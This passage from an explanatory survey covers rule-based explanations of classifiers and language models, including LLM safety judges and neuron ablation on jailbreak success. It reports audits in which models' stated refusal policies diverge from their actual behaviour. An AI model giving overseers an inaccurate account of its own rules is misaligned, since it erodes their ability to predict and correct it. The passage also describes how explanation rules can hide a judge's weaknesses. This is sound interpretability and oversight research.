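The rules may inherit most of these errors through the variables. Both versions use the classifier's activations, and if those already misrepresent a text, almost any sensible weighting will give the wrong answer. Neither version would reproduce errors that come from how the classifier combines its evidence, or from evidence outside the 16 variables. Whether or not this explanation is right, a fidelity of 88.8% is weak evidence that the rules describe this particular classifier, because rules for doing the task correctly have the same fidelity.

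The rules are more useful to an auditor who can run them alongside the classifier. The two disagreed on 397 texts, and the classifier was wrong on 95 of those (24%), compared with 8.5% of all texts. Disagreements are a sensible place to start looking for errors, though two-thirds of the errors are in texts where the rules and the classifier agree.

### Rules for language models used as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge texts, for instance to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, October 2025) describes GloVE, a method that produces global rules for such judges in everyday language.

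GloVE starts with local explanations. A second language model writes reasons for calling a prompt harmful and for calling it harmless, then condenses them into short phrases called concepts. LIME, an older method that estimates how much each word influenced a decision, picks out the words that counted towards each answer. A language model then discards any concept that those words do not support. One of the judges wrongly labelled "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. The explanation was: harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry.

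GloVE combines many such explanations into a global one by linking concepts that occurred together and repeatedly merging similar ones. A language model suggests several labels for each cluster of concepts, and a program that estimates whether one statement follows from another picks the label that fits the most concepts. This produces rules such as "harmful IF violent act DESPITE culinary context". Applying such a rule to a new prompt again requires judging whether the prompt contains something like a "culinary context", which is much less clear-cut than whether a patient is over 65.

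Gajcin and colleagues tested the rules on two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, using seven standard collections of prompts and other texts.

| Data set | Fidelity, Granite Guardian | Fidelity, LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98% | 97% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 97% |
| AgentHarm | 88% | 93% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 70% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 57% |
| XSTest | 74% | 60% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 73% |

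The top rows are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear, because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests are collections of harmful requests. A rule set that always answered "harmful" would agree with a competent judge nearly every time. XSTest is a better test because it includes safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, to catch excessive caution. A judge's exceptions matter most on these prompts, and the rules' answers differed from the judges' on 26% and 40% of XSTest cases.

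The numbers are also unstable. GloVE's fidelity to Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod was 74%, not 83%, in an ablation test in the same work. GELPE, an older method whose rules use individual words, did far worse than GloVE on most data sets for Granite Guardian, but it equalled or beat GloVE on six of the seven for LlamaGuard. GELPE's other scores suggest that on three of those six it did so by almost always answering "harmless".

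Gajcin and colleagues consider it a strength that the rules withstand rewording better than the judges do. They took 100 texts from OpenAIMod and added unrelated content around each one. The accuracy of the judge Granite Guardian fell by 29 percentage points, while that of its rules rose by 4. As with NeuroRule, rules that do better than the model hide its weakness. If the judge and the rules were about equally accurate before the change, as they were on the full data set, they must now disagree on at least about a third of the texts. An overseer who relied on the rules would believe that the judge still catches harmful content surrounded by unrelated text.

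### Overridden considerations and exceptions

A DESPITE clause names a consideration that was present but that the judge overrode, so the decision stayed the same. It is easy to mistake for an exception, which has nearly the opposite meaning because it names a condition that changes the decision.

In another example from Gajcin and colleagues, a judge labels "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" as harmful because of the weapon request, despite the video game context. The "despite" clause suggests an exception that the judge did not make but perhaps should have. Gajcin and colleagues point out that such a clause can show the user how to amend the judge's instructions, for instance by excluding fictional settings.

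GloVE applies a rule with a DESPITE clause only if the prompt contains the IF concept and at least one of the DESPITE concepts, which adds to the difficulty. The table compares this condition with an ordinary exception.

| Prompt | "Harmful IF weapon request DESPITE game context" | "Harmful if weapon request, unless game context" |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon request in a game | harmful | rule does not apply |
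| Weapon request, no game | rule does not apply | harmful |

Someone who reads "despite" in its everyday sense will expect the first rule to cover every weapon request, with or without a game. Under GloVE's definition, that rule doesn't cover weapon requests without a game, so only another rule, if there is one, could cover them.

GloVE can also produce rules that conflict where an exception is missing. Suppose a judge rejects the Minecraft question but accepts a question about forging a sword in a different game. The local explanations could then yield both "harmful IF weapon request DESPITE game context" and "harmless IF game context DESPITE weapon request". Both rules apply to any prompt that combines the two concepts. Neither includes whatever led the judge to treat the two questions differently, which is the exception an overseer would want to know.

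In a small user study, 18 employees used rules from GloVE or GELPE to predict a judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with GELPE, compared with about 50% for guessing. The difference between the two methods was not significant. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules, but the study cannot show whether the DESPITE clauses were the reason.

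### Tying rules to neurons

A variable that predicts a decision may play no part in producing it. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, May 2026) addresses this with MechaRule, a method that searches for neurons whose removal changes the model's behavior and then generates a rule for when this happens.

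The procedure begins with ordinary rules that separate the inputs on which the model succeeds from those on which it fails. The tasks were arithmetic and jailbreaking. In jailbreaking, "success" means a prompt gets the model to give harmful help it should refuse. A language model proposes the conditions for the rules, such as "first operand divisible by 3" or "result between 175 and 200". These rules divide the inputs into groups for the next step. A fast approximate method narrows down the neurons worth testing, to about 43,000 in the smallest model.

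MechaRule then ablates neurons, which here means replacing a neuron's output with its average value while the model writes its answer. Testing neurons individually would take too long, so it ablates a group at once. If hardly anything changes, it discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and repeats the test, until it reaches single neurons whose ablation reverses the outcome on roughly a fifth or more of the test inputs. For each of these neurons, it learns a rule that predicts which inputs the ablation will affect.

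The resulting rules have an unusual form, such as "if the result is between 175 and 200, switching off this neuron spoils the answer". This rule describes how the model works, and an engineer can check it by experiment, but an approval board cannot use it to predict what the model will decide.

Across three models and two tasks, the search found 1,749 influential neurons. For at least 97.6% of the correct sums and successful jailbreaks, ablating one of these neurons reversed the outcome. But only 399 of the neurons had a rule that predicted their effect well on unseen inputs, scoring at least 0.70 on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The share with such a rule ranged from 114 of 135 neurons for arithmetic in Qwen2-7B to 28 of 945 for jailbreaking in GPT-J, a model from 2021.

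Sovrano and colleagues checked whether the starting rules mattered by scrambling the success labels before extracting the rules. The number of neurons with good rules fell from 399 to 124. The number was 342 when they used no starting rules and instead grouped inputs by the similarity of their internal activations, so real starting rules helped, but not by much.

The group search also misses some neurons. Where the researchers were able to test every candidate neuron separately, MechaRule had found 129 of the 133 with the strongest effects but only 791 of 1,198 overall. The search can miss a neuron with a weak effect when the group containing it shows no change. The method is therefore better at finding a model's main mechanisms than its minor ones, and an exception could depend on either.

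Ablation shows that a neuron is necessary for a result in a given setting but, as Sovrano and colleagues stress, not that the neuron is sufficient or that the rule attached to it is the only correct description. The largest model they tested has 7 billion parameters.

### Rules about retrieved documents

Naming the conditions is much less of a problem when they concern whole documents. A retrieval-augmented system looks up sources and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (October 2025), Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues explain an answer with rules about which of these sources were present. An overseer can open and read any document that a rule mentions.

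In their example, someone at a clinic asks for the most effective treatment for fatigue from Long COVID. The system retrieves three medical documents and recommends calcium supplements, which do not work. The user specifies the kind of answer to look for, in this case any treatment that is not on a list of effective ones, and a second language model checks each answer against the list. The method can then find two types of rule:

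- A retention rule: whenever document 2 is among the sources, the answer is an ineffective treatment.
- An omission rule: whenever document 2 is left out, the answer is an effective one.

Rorseth and colleagues accept a rule only if it holds for every combination of the retrieved sources. With three documents, confirming the retention rule means checking all four combinations that include document 2. Ten documents have 1,024 combinations, but the search can often skip most of them. For retention rules, it starts with all the documents and works down to smaller sets. If the answer for one set lacks the property in question, no rule based on part of that set can hold.

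The rules therefore have no exceptions among the combinations for that question, provided the model and the checker answer consistently. They do not cover a differently worded question or documents the system might retrieve later.

This strictness can hide a problem even among the combinations for one question. Suppose document 2 recommends calcium and document 3 is a newer study that refutes that advice. The model recommends calcium only when document 2 is present without document 3, and otherwise answers correctly. A retention rule for bad answers must hold when all the documents are present, and an omission rule for bad answers must hold when none are. The model answers correctly in both cases, so the search would report no rule for bad answers, although the system gives dangerous advice whenever it retrieves the old paper and misses the new one. Describing this would take a rule that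 combines the presence of one document with the absence of another, which neither type allows.

### Asking the model for its rule

A language model can also describe its own rules when asked. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reviews earlier findings that such explanations are often plausible but sometimes systematically fail to describe what determined the decision. The explanations are hard to check because researchers rarely know the true rule.

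The best-controlled test avoids this problem by training models to use known weights. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices by giving each attribute a fixed weight. When choosing a flat, for instance, a model might learn to give rent a large weight and noise a small one. After confirming that the models' choices followed the weights, the researchers asked the models to report how much each attribute counted. The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation further.

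This is good evidence that the models had some access to what drove their choices, because the weights were new and the models could not have guessed them from general knowledge. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones. The test also used weights that apply in every case, so it does not show whether a model would mention an exception. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

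*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) addresses exceptions more directly, although the models' true rules are unknown. It compares the safety policies that models state with their actual behavior. All four models stated the same absolute rule, that they would refuse every request for advice about poisoning animals. Their scores for consistency with that rule ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 once the tests included paraphrases and further harmful variants. The stated rule omitted exceptions, and its wording did not help distinguish the most consistent model from the least.

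The audit also found a case where a model's stated policy was stricter than its behavior. GPT-4.1 described its policy on some requests about religion as conditional, which suggests that it would refuse some of them. But when the researchers asked for social media posts promoting Hinduism or Buddhism, every model complied with nearly every request. An overseer who trusted the stated policy would have expected more refusals.

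Checking a stated rule against a sample of decisions may not show whether the rule is correct. In a pilot experiment in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), a frontier model had to infer one party's private exceptions to a public rule from records of past decisions. Two calls with identical input gave the same answers on every test item, but the rules they stated differed on 450 other valid items. Two smaller models, which had to write the exceptions as changes to a network's weights, both left out the same term. Their versions fitted every record, so checking them against the records could not have caught the omission, but they gave 1,575 wrong decisions across all possible inputs.

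Models that give the same answers on ordinary inputs can follow different rules. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied 79 small language models that had learned to turn statements into questions. The training sentences fitted two rules equally well: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary. For "the boy who can swim has left", only the second rule gives "has the boy who can swim left?" All the models were perfect on ordinary sentences, but on unusual ones like this, some followed the first rule and others the second. Either rule would have had 100% fidelity to every model on the ordinary sentences.

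Writing the rule into the model's instructions, where an overseer could read it as the explanation, may not avoid the problem. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tested three models playing poker and found that putting the decision rule in the prompt did not reliably make any of them follow it more often than other prompts did. One of them, Haiku, was limited by how well it applied the rule rather than by whether it knew it.

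## Explaining one decision with a rule that holds

When a doctor reviews one patient's case, the local rule she needs to explain the model's decision can be very short. She will naturally assume that the model decides the same way for everyone who meets the rule's conditions, but often it doesn't. Some methods check the rule on a sample of cases. Others prove that it holds for every input the model could receive, and their rules are usually longer.

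### Anchors and LORE

Anchors, the best-known method for explaining single decisions with rules, relies on sampling. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines an anchor as a rule under which altering the rest of the case almost never changes the model's decision. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicted that a person earned at most $50,000 a year, and the anchor was that the person had no education beyond high school.

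The search starts from a rule with no conditions. In each round, it forms candidate rules by adding one more of the case's feature values, estimates each candidate's precision, and keeps the best. It stops when a rule reaches the target precision, which was 95% in most of the 2016 experiments. To estimate precision, the program copies whole rows from a data set, overwrites the features in the rule with the case's values, and runs the model on the modified rows.

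Anchors measures precision and coverage on artificial cases. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) formally defines the goal of Anchors as finding the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

With τ at 0.95 and δ at 0.05, the rule may be wrong about one sampled case in twenty, and there is up to a 5% chance that the sample was unrepresentative and the rule's error rate is higher.

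A rule can meet this guarantee and still omit an important exception. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 patients in the invented hospital are 65 or over. Anchors could return "if 65 or over, admit" for a 70-year-old without asthma. The model sends home the 80 older patients with asthma, so the rule's precision is about 98%, above the target.

The guarantee also depends on how the program draws its samples. To explain why an image classifier labeled a photograph "zebra", Ribeiro and colleagues kept a few patches of the photograph and filled the rest with pieces of random images. The classifier still labeled about 95% of the resulting images "zebra", so the label required neither four legs nor a head. But these test images looked nothing like real photographs, as the researchers acknowledge, so the 95% precision may not hold for photographs of animals.

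There is good evidence that people can use these rules. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) reports a user study in which people given anchors predicted a model's decisions on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than people given linear explanations or none. An anchor also has a clear boundary, since anyone can see whether a new case meets its conditions.

LORE, introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018), draws its sample closer to the case. It starts with copies of the case and mixes and alters their values over ten generations, favouring those that remain similar to the original. Half of these neighbours should get the same decision as the case and half the opposite one. LORE then fits a decision tree to the model's decisions on the neighbours, and the path the case follows through the tree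 becomes the rule.

The tree also yields counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would reverse the decision. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a model refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old with no job and no car. The rule is "if the applicant is 25 or under, has no job and asks for more than 5,000, refuse". One counterfactual rule grants the loan to someone over 25 who asks for 5,000 or less, and another grants it to a clerk with a car.

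Both kinds of rule describe the tree exactly, but the tree may differ from the model. On German credit data, the trees scored 0.988 for fidelity on the artificial neighbours, yet for 7.5% of applicants the tree gave a different decision from the one it was supposed to explain. On records of criminal defendants, this happened in 5.8% of cases. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the rule's decision with the one in the file.

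### Rules without counterexamples

If nothing else matters, then no possible input that meets the conditions should get a different decision. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, holds anchors to this literal reading and argues that explanations in high-risk settings should pass it. The rules that do are called abductive explanations. Write v for the case, κ(v) = c for the model's decision, and X for a set of features. The set X is sufficient if

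for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features that becomes insufficient if it loses any one of them. It therefore meets the strict standard of global consistency and has no unnecessary conditions.

A simple deletion algorithm finds one:

1. Start with all the feature values of the case. Together they fix the decision, because they leave only one possible input.
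2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Ask a solver whether some input that keeps the remaining values gets a different decision.
4. If there is no such input, drop the feature for good. If there is one, put the feature back.
5. Go on to the next feature until each has had one test.

The solver needs the model written out as a logical formula, so this only works for someone with access to the model's internals.

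One test per feature is enough because adding conditions to a sufficient rule can never make it insufficient. If removing the tail condition alone allows a counterexample, removing it along with others does too. The resulting rule is minimal, meaning that every condition is necessary given the others, but testing the features in a different order may produce a shorter rule. Finding the shortest one is computationally much harder.

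### The pit viper and the toad

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) works through a toy model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model scores each class by checking one condition, then predicts the class with the highest score.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pit viper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
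| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | **0.0079** |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | **0.0290** | −0.0445 |

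The model classifies the pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this with the rule "if no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, reptile". (The example lists the viper as toothless, although vipers have fangs.) The toad in the same data also meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Two of the conditions are also irrelevant, since the model does not use hair or teeth.

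A chicken is a more awkward counterexample than the toad. It has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, and the model classifies any feathered animal without milk as a bird. Since every bird is a counterexample, the rule probably missed Anchors' own precision target as well, so the example shows a bad rule rather than a good one with a rare exception.

Ignatiev and colleagues repair the faulty rule with the deletion algorithm, testing the features outside the rule first so that the rule's own conditions are more likely to be kept. The table tracks the seven features the model uses. A feature must stay if letting it take any value allows another class to score higher than reptile.

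| Feature freed | Highest possible rival | Lowest possible reptile score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | bird, 0.2853 | 0.0290 | stays |
| Backbone | invertebrate, 0.1088 | 0.0290 | stays |
| Venom | mammal, −0.0537 | −0.0445 | goes |
| Legs | bug, 0.1842 | −0.0445 | stays |
| Tail | amphibian, 0.0079 | −0.0445 | stays |
| Milk | mammal, 0.3615 | −0.0445 | stays |
| Fins | fish, 0.1946 | −0.0445 | stays |

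The repaired rule has six conditions: *if no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail, reptile.* It excludes the toad and the chicken, and no possible animal is an exception to it.

The rule correctly omits venom, the only feature that raises the reptile score, because the model classifies any animal that meets the other six conditions as a reptile, whether or not it is venomous. If the algorithm had freed the tail before the venom, it would have dropped the tail and kept the venom, since 0.0290 is higher than any score an amphibian can get. The decision therefore has two minimal explanations, and a reviewer who sees one shouldn't conclude that the features missing from it play no part in the decision.

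Almost every condition in the repaired rule excludes a rival class, as is typical of exact rules. This makes exact rules useful for finding exceptions, because each necessary condition rules out some input that meets all the others but gets a different decision. In the invented hospital, if the model treats every possible patient as the table of its decisions suggests, the exact rule for a 70-year-old without asthma is "if 65 or over, no asthma and a blood pressure reading on file, admit". A doctor who reads "no asthma" among the reasons for an admission learns that asthma could have reversed the decision, which she couldn't learn from "if 65 or over, admit".

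Exact rules can be short. For a bear, the algorithm ends with a single condition, milk, because no other class can score as high as 0.3615.

### How often sampled rules fail

Checking an existing rule is quicker than building a new one because it takes only one solver query. The solver looks for an input that meets the rule's conditions but gets a different decision, and if one exists, returns it as a counterexample. Ignatiev and colleagues ran this check on the Anchors rule for every distinct case in five data sets. The models were boosted trees with 50 trees per class. Boosted trees are a common type of ensemble that adds up the scores of many small trees.

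| Data set | What the model predicts | Anchors rules with a counterexample | Mean conditions, Anchors | Mean conditions, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | income over $50,000 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending | a loan going bad | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | reoffending after prison | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas | a defendant's risk of reoffending | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german | good or bad credit risk | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

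The lengths in the last column also include the few Anchors rules that were correct but too long, which the program trimmed. Searching for the shortest exact rule instead cut the German credit average from 9.0 conditions to 6.3.

The lending result suggests that a short rule is safe when the model's decisions depend on few conditions. Exact rules for that model need only 1.4 conditions on average, so rules that average 1.3 leave out little. The German credit model uses far more of its 21 features for each decision, so no rule with about two conditions could account for them all.

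Rule length also complicates the comparison with LIME, which assigns weights to features. Ignatiev and colleagues turned LIME's top features into rules, and on four of the five data sets fewer of these rules had counterexamples than the Anchors rules (61.3% against 80.5% on the adult data set, for instance). But they had set LIME to use as many features as an exact explanation needed, so its rules were longer.

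A rule fails if it has even one counterexample among all possible inputs, so a high failure rate does not mean that the rules are usually wrong. These percentages count a rule with one counterexample the same as a rule with a million. A doctor would want to know whether she is ever likely to meet a counterexample, and the percentages don't show this.

### Counterexamples that cannot occur

A solver checks many inputs that could never reach the model. For example, if a data set records relationship and marital status separately, the solver will count an unmarried husband as a counterexample. Marques-Silva acknowledges this criticism of the 2019 results.

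Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured the effect of restricting which counterexamples count. They first searched each data set for regularities among the features, such as "if husband, then married", and kept those with no exceptions in the data searched. They then repeated the check, allowing only counterexamples that satisfied every regularity they had kept. The table gives the average share of Anchors rules that passed, over 62 versions of 24 data sets.

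| Type of model | All inputs allowed | Impossible inputs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.03% | 73.85% |
| Boosted trees | 13.85% | 73.0% |
| Binarized neural networks | 6.57% | 70.1% |

Binarized networks are neural networks whose internal values can each be only one of two numbers. For all three types, about two-thirds of the failures disappeared, so the critics were largely right about the earlier figures. But more than a quarter of the Anchors rules still had a counterexample that broke none of the regularities.

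Excluding impossible inputs, such as unmarried husbands, also makes exact rules shorter, because they no longer need conditions to rule those inputs out. For boosted trees on the adult data, the average length of the shortest exact rule fell from 5.02 conditions to 2.84. That is about as long as the Anchors rules in the 2019 test, although the data in that test were prepared differently.

It is difficult to decide which cases are impossible. Yu and colleagues tested their regularities on data that the search had not used, and the average one held for about 99% of cases. But the search found around 2,000 regularities per data set, and the checker dismisses a case as impossible if it breaks even one. With 2,000 regularities at 99.08% accuracy, a new case would break about 18 on average. The breaches may be concentrated in a few unusual people, but these are the people most likely to be exceptions.

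This could go wrong in the invented hospital, where none of the 120 younger asthma patients with normal blood pressure had a fever. A program searching the 10,000 records for regularities would find the pattern "if under 65 with normal blood pressure and asthma, then no fever", with no exceptions. Nothing in medicine supports this pattern, and a patient who breaks it could arrive tomorrow. The model admits younger patients with fever and sends home those with asthma, so a patient with both is a good candidate for a counterexample, but the checker would discard it.

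Yu and colleagues partly remedy this with a program that can list the regularities an explanation relied on, so a person can judge whether each is a fact about the world or an accident of the data. A doctor could accept "husbands are married" and reject "young asthmatics never have fever". Marques-Silva thinks that even with the improved figures, rules from sampling are unlikely to help build trust in AI. This seems fair for high-risk decisions, since a quarter or more of the rules still failed, but some of those rules fail only in cases that are possible and very rare.

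### Exact rules for neural networks

According to Marques-Silva, exact methods by 2023 worked well in practice for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, but were still too slow for large neural networks. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduced the computation needed for networks that classify images.

Their method tracks ranges of values through the network. In their small example, a network given the input (0, 1, 1) scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. To test whether the second and third features settle the decision, they fix both at 1 and let the first vary between 0 and 1. The class 1 score then stays between 15 and 22, and the class 2 score between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so the two features are sufficient.

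This becomes slow in a large network, so the program first merges neurons that behave alike. The smaller network gives wider ranges that always contain the true ones, so any rule proved on it also holds for the original network. If the ranges overlap, they don't settle whether the rule holds, and the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the example, the third feature alone is sufficient, but the smallest network gives ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap. After one round of splitting, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that the feature is sufficient.

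Bassan and colleagues compared this with Anchors on 100 images from each of three standard collections.

| Images | Anchors explanations that were sufficient | Time per image, Anchors | Time, exact, full network | Time, exact, merged neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 25% | 0.56 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% | 1.17 seconds | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |
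| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 17% | 0.14 seconds | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours |

SIS, another sampling method, did worse on all three, with 22%, 0% and 6%.

The counterexamples behind these failures were altered versions of a real picture, not impossible inputs like unmarried husbands, because Bassan and colleagues let the remaining pixels change only within a limited range around the original image. But a solver can find a precise combination of small changes that no camera would produce by chance. The limit also weakens the guarantee for the exact explanations, which hold only for images near the original, not for every image with the same fixed pixels.

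These explanations are also too long to read as rules. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, they still contained an average of 204 pixels. A reviewer can view one as a highlighted region on a picture but can't easily apply it to the next picture.

Exact methods can be faster than Anchors. In the 2022 tests, explaining a boosted-tree decision exactly took about 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds for Anchors. For binarized networks, the exact method took about 0.2 seconds and Anchors took 11. On the German credit data in 2019, checking an Anchors rule took 1.3 seconds, repairing it took 8.3, and finding the shortest exact rule took 63. Yu, Liu and Zhang note that Anchors can need several hours for one explanation in some settings because it runs the model so many times. Yu and colleagues made Anchors almost nine times faster on Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, by storing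 half-finished rules and adapting them to similar inputs.

### Rules with a guaranteed probability

When exact checking is impossible, a reviewer can still demand a stricter probability than 95%. The arithmetic is simple for a single rule fixed in advance. If its true precision is below τ, then the chance that n randomly drawn cases all agree with it is below τⁿ. To be 95% confident of a given precision, a tester who finds no counterexample needs:

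| Precision to establish | Cases needed, all agreeing with the rule |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Anchors compares many candidate rules and so needs more samples, but the numbers grow in the same way.

In the invented hospital, the rule "if 65 or over, admit" is wrong about 2% of older patients, so the stricter 99% target would require the search to add "no asthma". A test on 59 older patients would include no asthma patients about 30% of the time, while a test on 299 would almost certainly include at least one. But even if all 20 patients without a blood pressure reading were 65 or over, they would make up only about 0.5% of the patients who meet the longer rule. That rule would therefore pass, and the doctor still wouldn't know about them.

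The Alan Turing Institute warns that raising the precision target too far can also leave Anchors unable to find a suitable rule. It notes too that the method needs continuous features, such as age, divided into bands, which can create arbitrary cut-offs. Even a high precision figure applies only to the population the test cases came from. A rule tested on last year's patients is not guaranteed to be as precise at a hospital that has since opened a respiratory clinic.

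### Choosing a rule for a case review

If a hospital's model is a boosted tree and the vendor provides access to it, the safe routine that takes the least effort is to generate a short rule by sampling and then check it with a solver. If the rule passes, the doctor can rely on it for any patient who meets its conditions. If it fails, she should see both the counterexample and the repaired rule, because she can often tell at once whether such a patient could exist. If so, she has reason to use the repaired rule. Otherwise, there is reason to add a constraint that excludes such patients, record who vouched for it, and run the check again.

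The exact rule matters most when people will use it beyond the case at hand, for example when a doctor defends a discharge by pointing to how the model treats similar patients, or when she stops checking patients who meet the rule. It is also worth the extra seconds when a wrong decision would be hard to reverse. A rule with nine conditions may be too long for her to remember, but she can still scan it for a condition that should not be there.

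For a large neural network, or a model whose vendor allows only queries, a sampled rule may be all she can get. It should come with its precision target, the confidence level and a description of the cases used to estimate its precision. She can then treat it as a summary of how the model usually decides such cases, and look separately at anything unusual about this patient, such as a blank field. If she only wants to know why the model made this decision and won't apply the rule to anyone else, its counterexamples matter less, but the rule can still include conditions that had no influence on the decision, like the pit viper's hair and teeth.

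A patient who wants to know what would have changed the outcome needs a counterfactual rule like those LORE provides. Anyone passing on such a rule should first make the suggested change in the patient's record and run the model once, because the rule comes from a decision tree that may not match the model's behavior.

The doctor can't learn from any of these rules where else the model departs from its general explanation. Finding those places requires a search across all the model's rules, though the cases she reviews can help with it. Each plausible counterexample that the solver returns is a patient about whom a short rule would have misled her. An auditor who collects these counterexamples may find that many of the patients have asthma.

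## Measuring how closely the rules match the model

For a set of N cases, the formula for fidelity is

fidelity = (number of cases x with R(x) = M(x)) / N.

In the invented hospital, the rule and the model disagree on 400 of the 10,000 patients, so fidelity is 9,600 / 10,000 = 96%.

Subgroup fidelity applies the same formula to a single group. The rule and the model agree on 120 of the 200 asthma patients, so fidelity for asthma is 60%. That figure averages 100% for the younger patients and 0% for the older ones. Overall fidelity barely reflects these differences because asthma patients are only 2% of the total. A rule that disagreed with the model on all of them would lose just two percentage points.

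Fidelity is calculated with different formulas, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. *ExplainReduce* (2025), a method for condensing many local explanations into a few, defines fidelity as an average error, so lower is better. Models that predict a number, such as a price, need a formula that doesn't count exact matches, because two such predictions are almost never identical. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) uses R², the share of the variation in a network's outputs that a simpler model accounts for. A linear formula fitted to a network's predictions of medical insurance costs scored 0.92. But it predicted the real costs worse than a linear formula fitted directly to the data (0.67 against 0.78), while the network itself scored 0.87. The small part of the network's predictions that the explanation missed therefore contained what made the network more accurate than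 a linear formula.

### When one decision dominates

Suppose a lender's model approves 98% of applicants. The rule "always approve" has 98% fidelity to the model, but an overseer can't learn anything from it about who gets refused.

Computing fidelity separately for each of the model's decisions exposes this at once: the rule matches 100% of the approvals and 0% of the refusals. Cohen's kappa does it in a single number, by discounting the agreement that would occur by chance:

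κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the fidelity, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the rules and the model gave each decision as often as they do, but independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the lender, pₑ = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98, the same as p₀, so kappa is 0.

To compute these figures for the hospital, suppose the rule sends home 5,000 of the 10,000 patients.

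| | Model sends home | Model admits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: send home | 4,700 | 300 |
| Rule: admit | 100 | 4,900 |

The rule matches 97.9% of the model's discharges and 94.2% of its admissions, and kappa is 0.92. All three figures are high, but none of them reveals the omitted asthma exception. They correct for one decision being much more common than the other, which isn't the case at this hospital.

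Kappa also counts in full any agreement that arises because the rules and the model are both good at the same task. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, fitted rules to three types of model on 30 data sets. With the method they chose for their later experiments, the average kappa on test data was 0.83 for random forests, 0.82 for boosted trees and 0.83 for support vector machines, an older type of classifier. They also fitted rules to the correct answers, without using the models. Those rules scored 0.84, 0.84 and 0.76 against the same three types. For random forests and boosted trees, then, rules fitted without the model's decisions matched those decisions slightly better than rules fitted to them. A developer can guard against being misled by such agreement by publishing the kappa of rules fitted to the correct answers,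 along with fidelity on the cases the model gets wrong. On those cases, J-Miner's rules matched only about two-thirds of the model's decisions.

### Gaps between groups

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, defined two measures of how unevenly an explanation fits different groups. Write F for overall fidelity, F_g for fidelity within group g, and G for the number of groups. Then:

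- maximum gap = the largest value of F − F_g over all groups;
- mean gap = the average of |F_g − F_h| over all G(G − 1)/2 pairs of groups.

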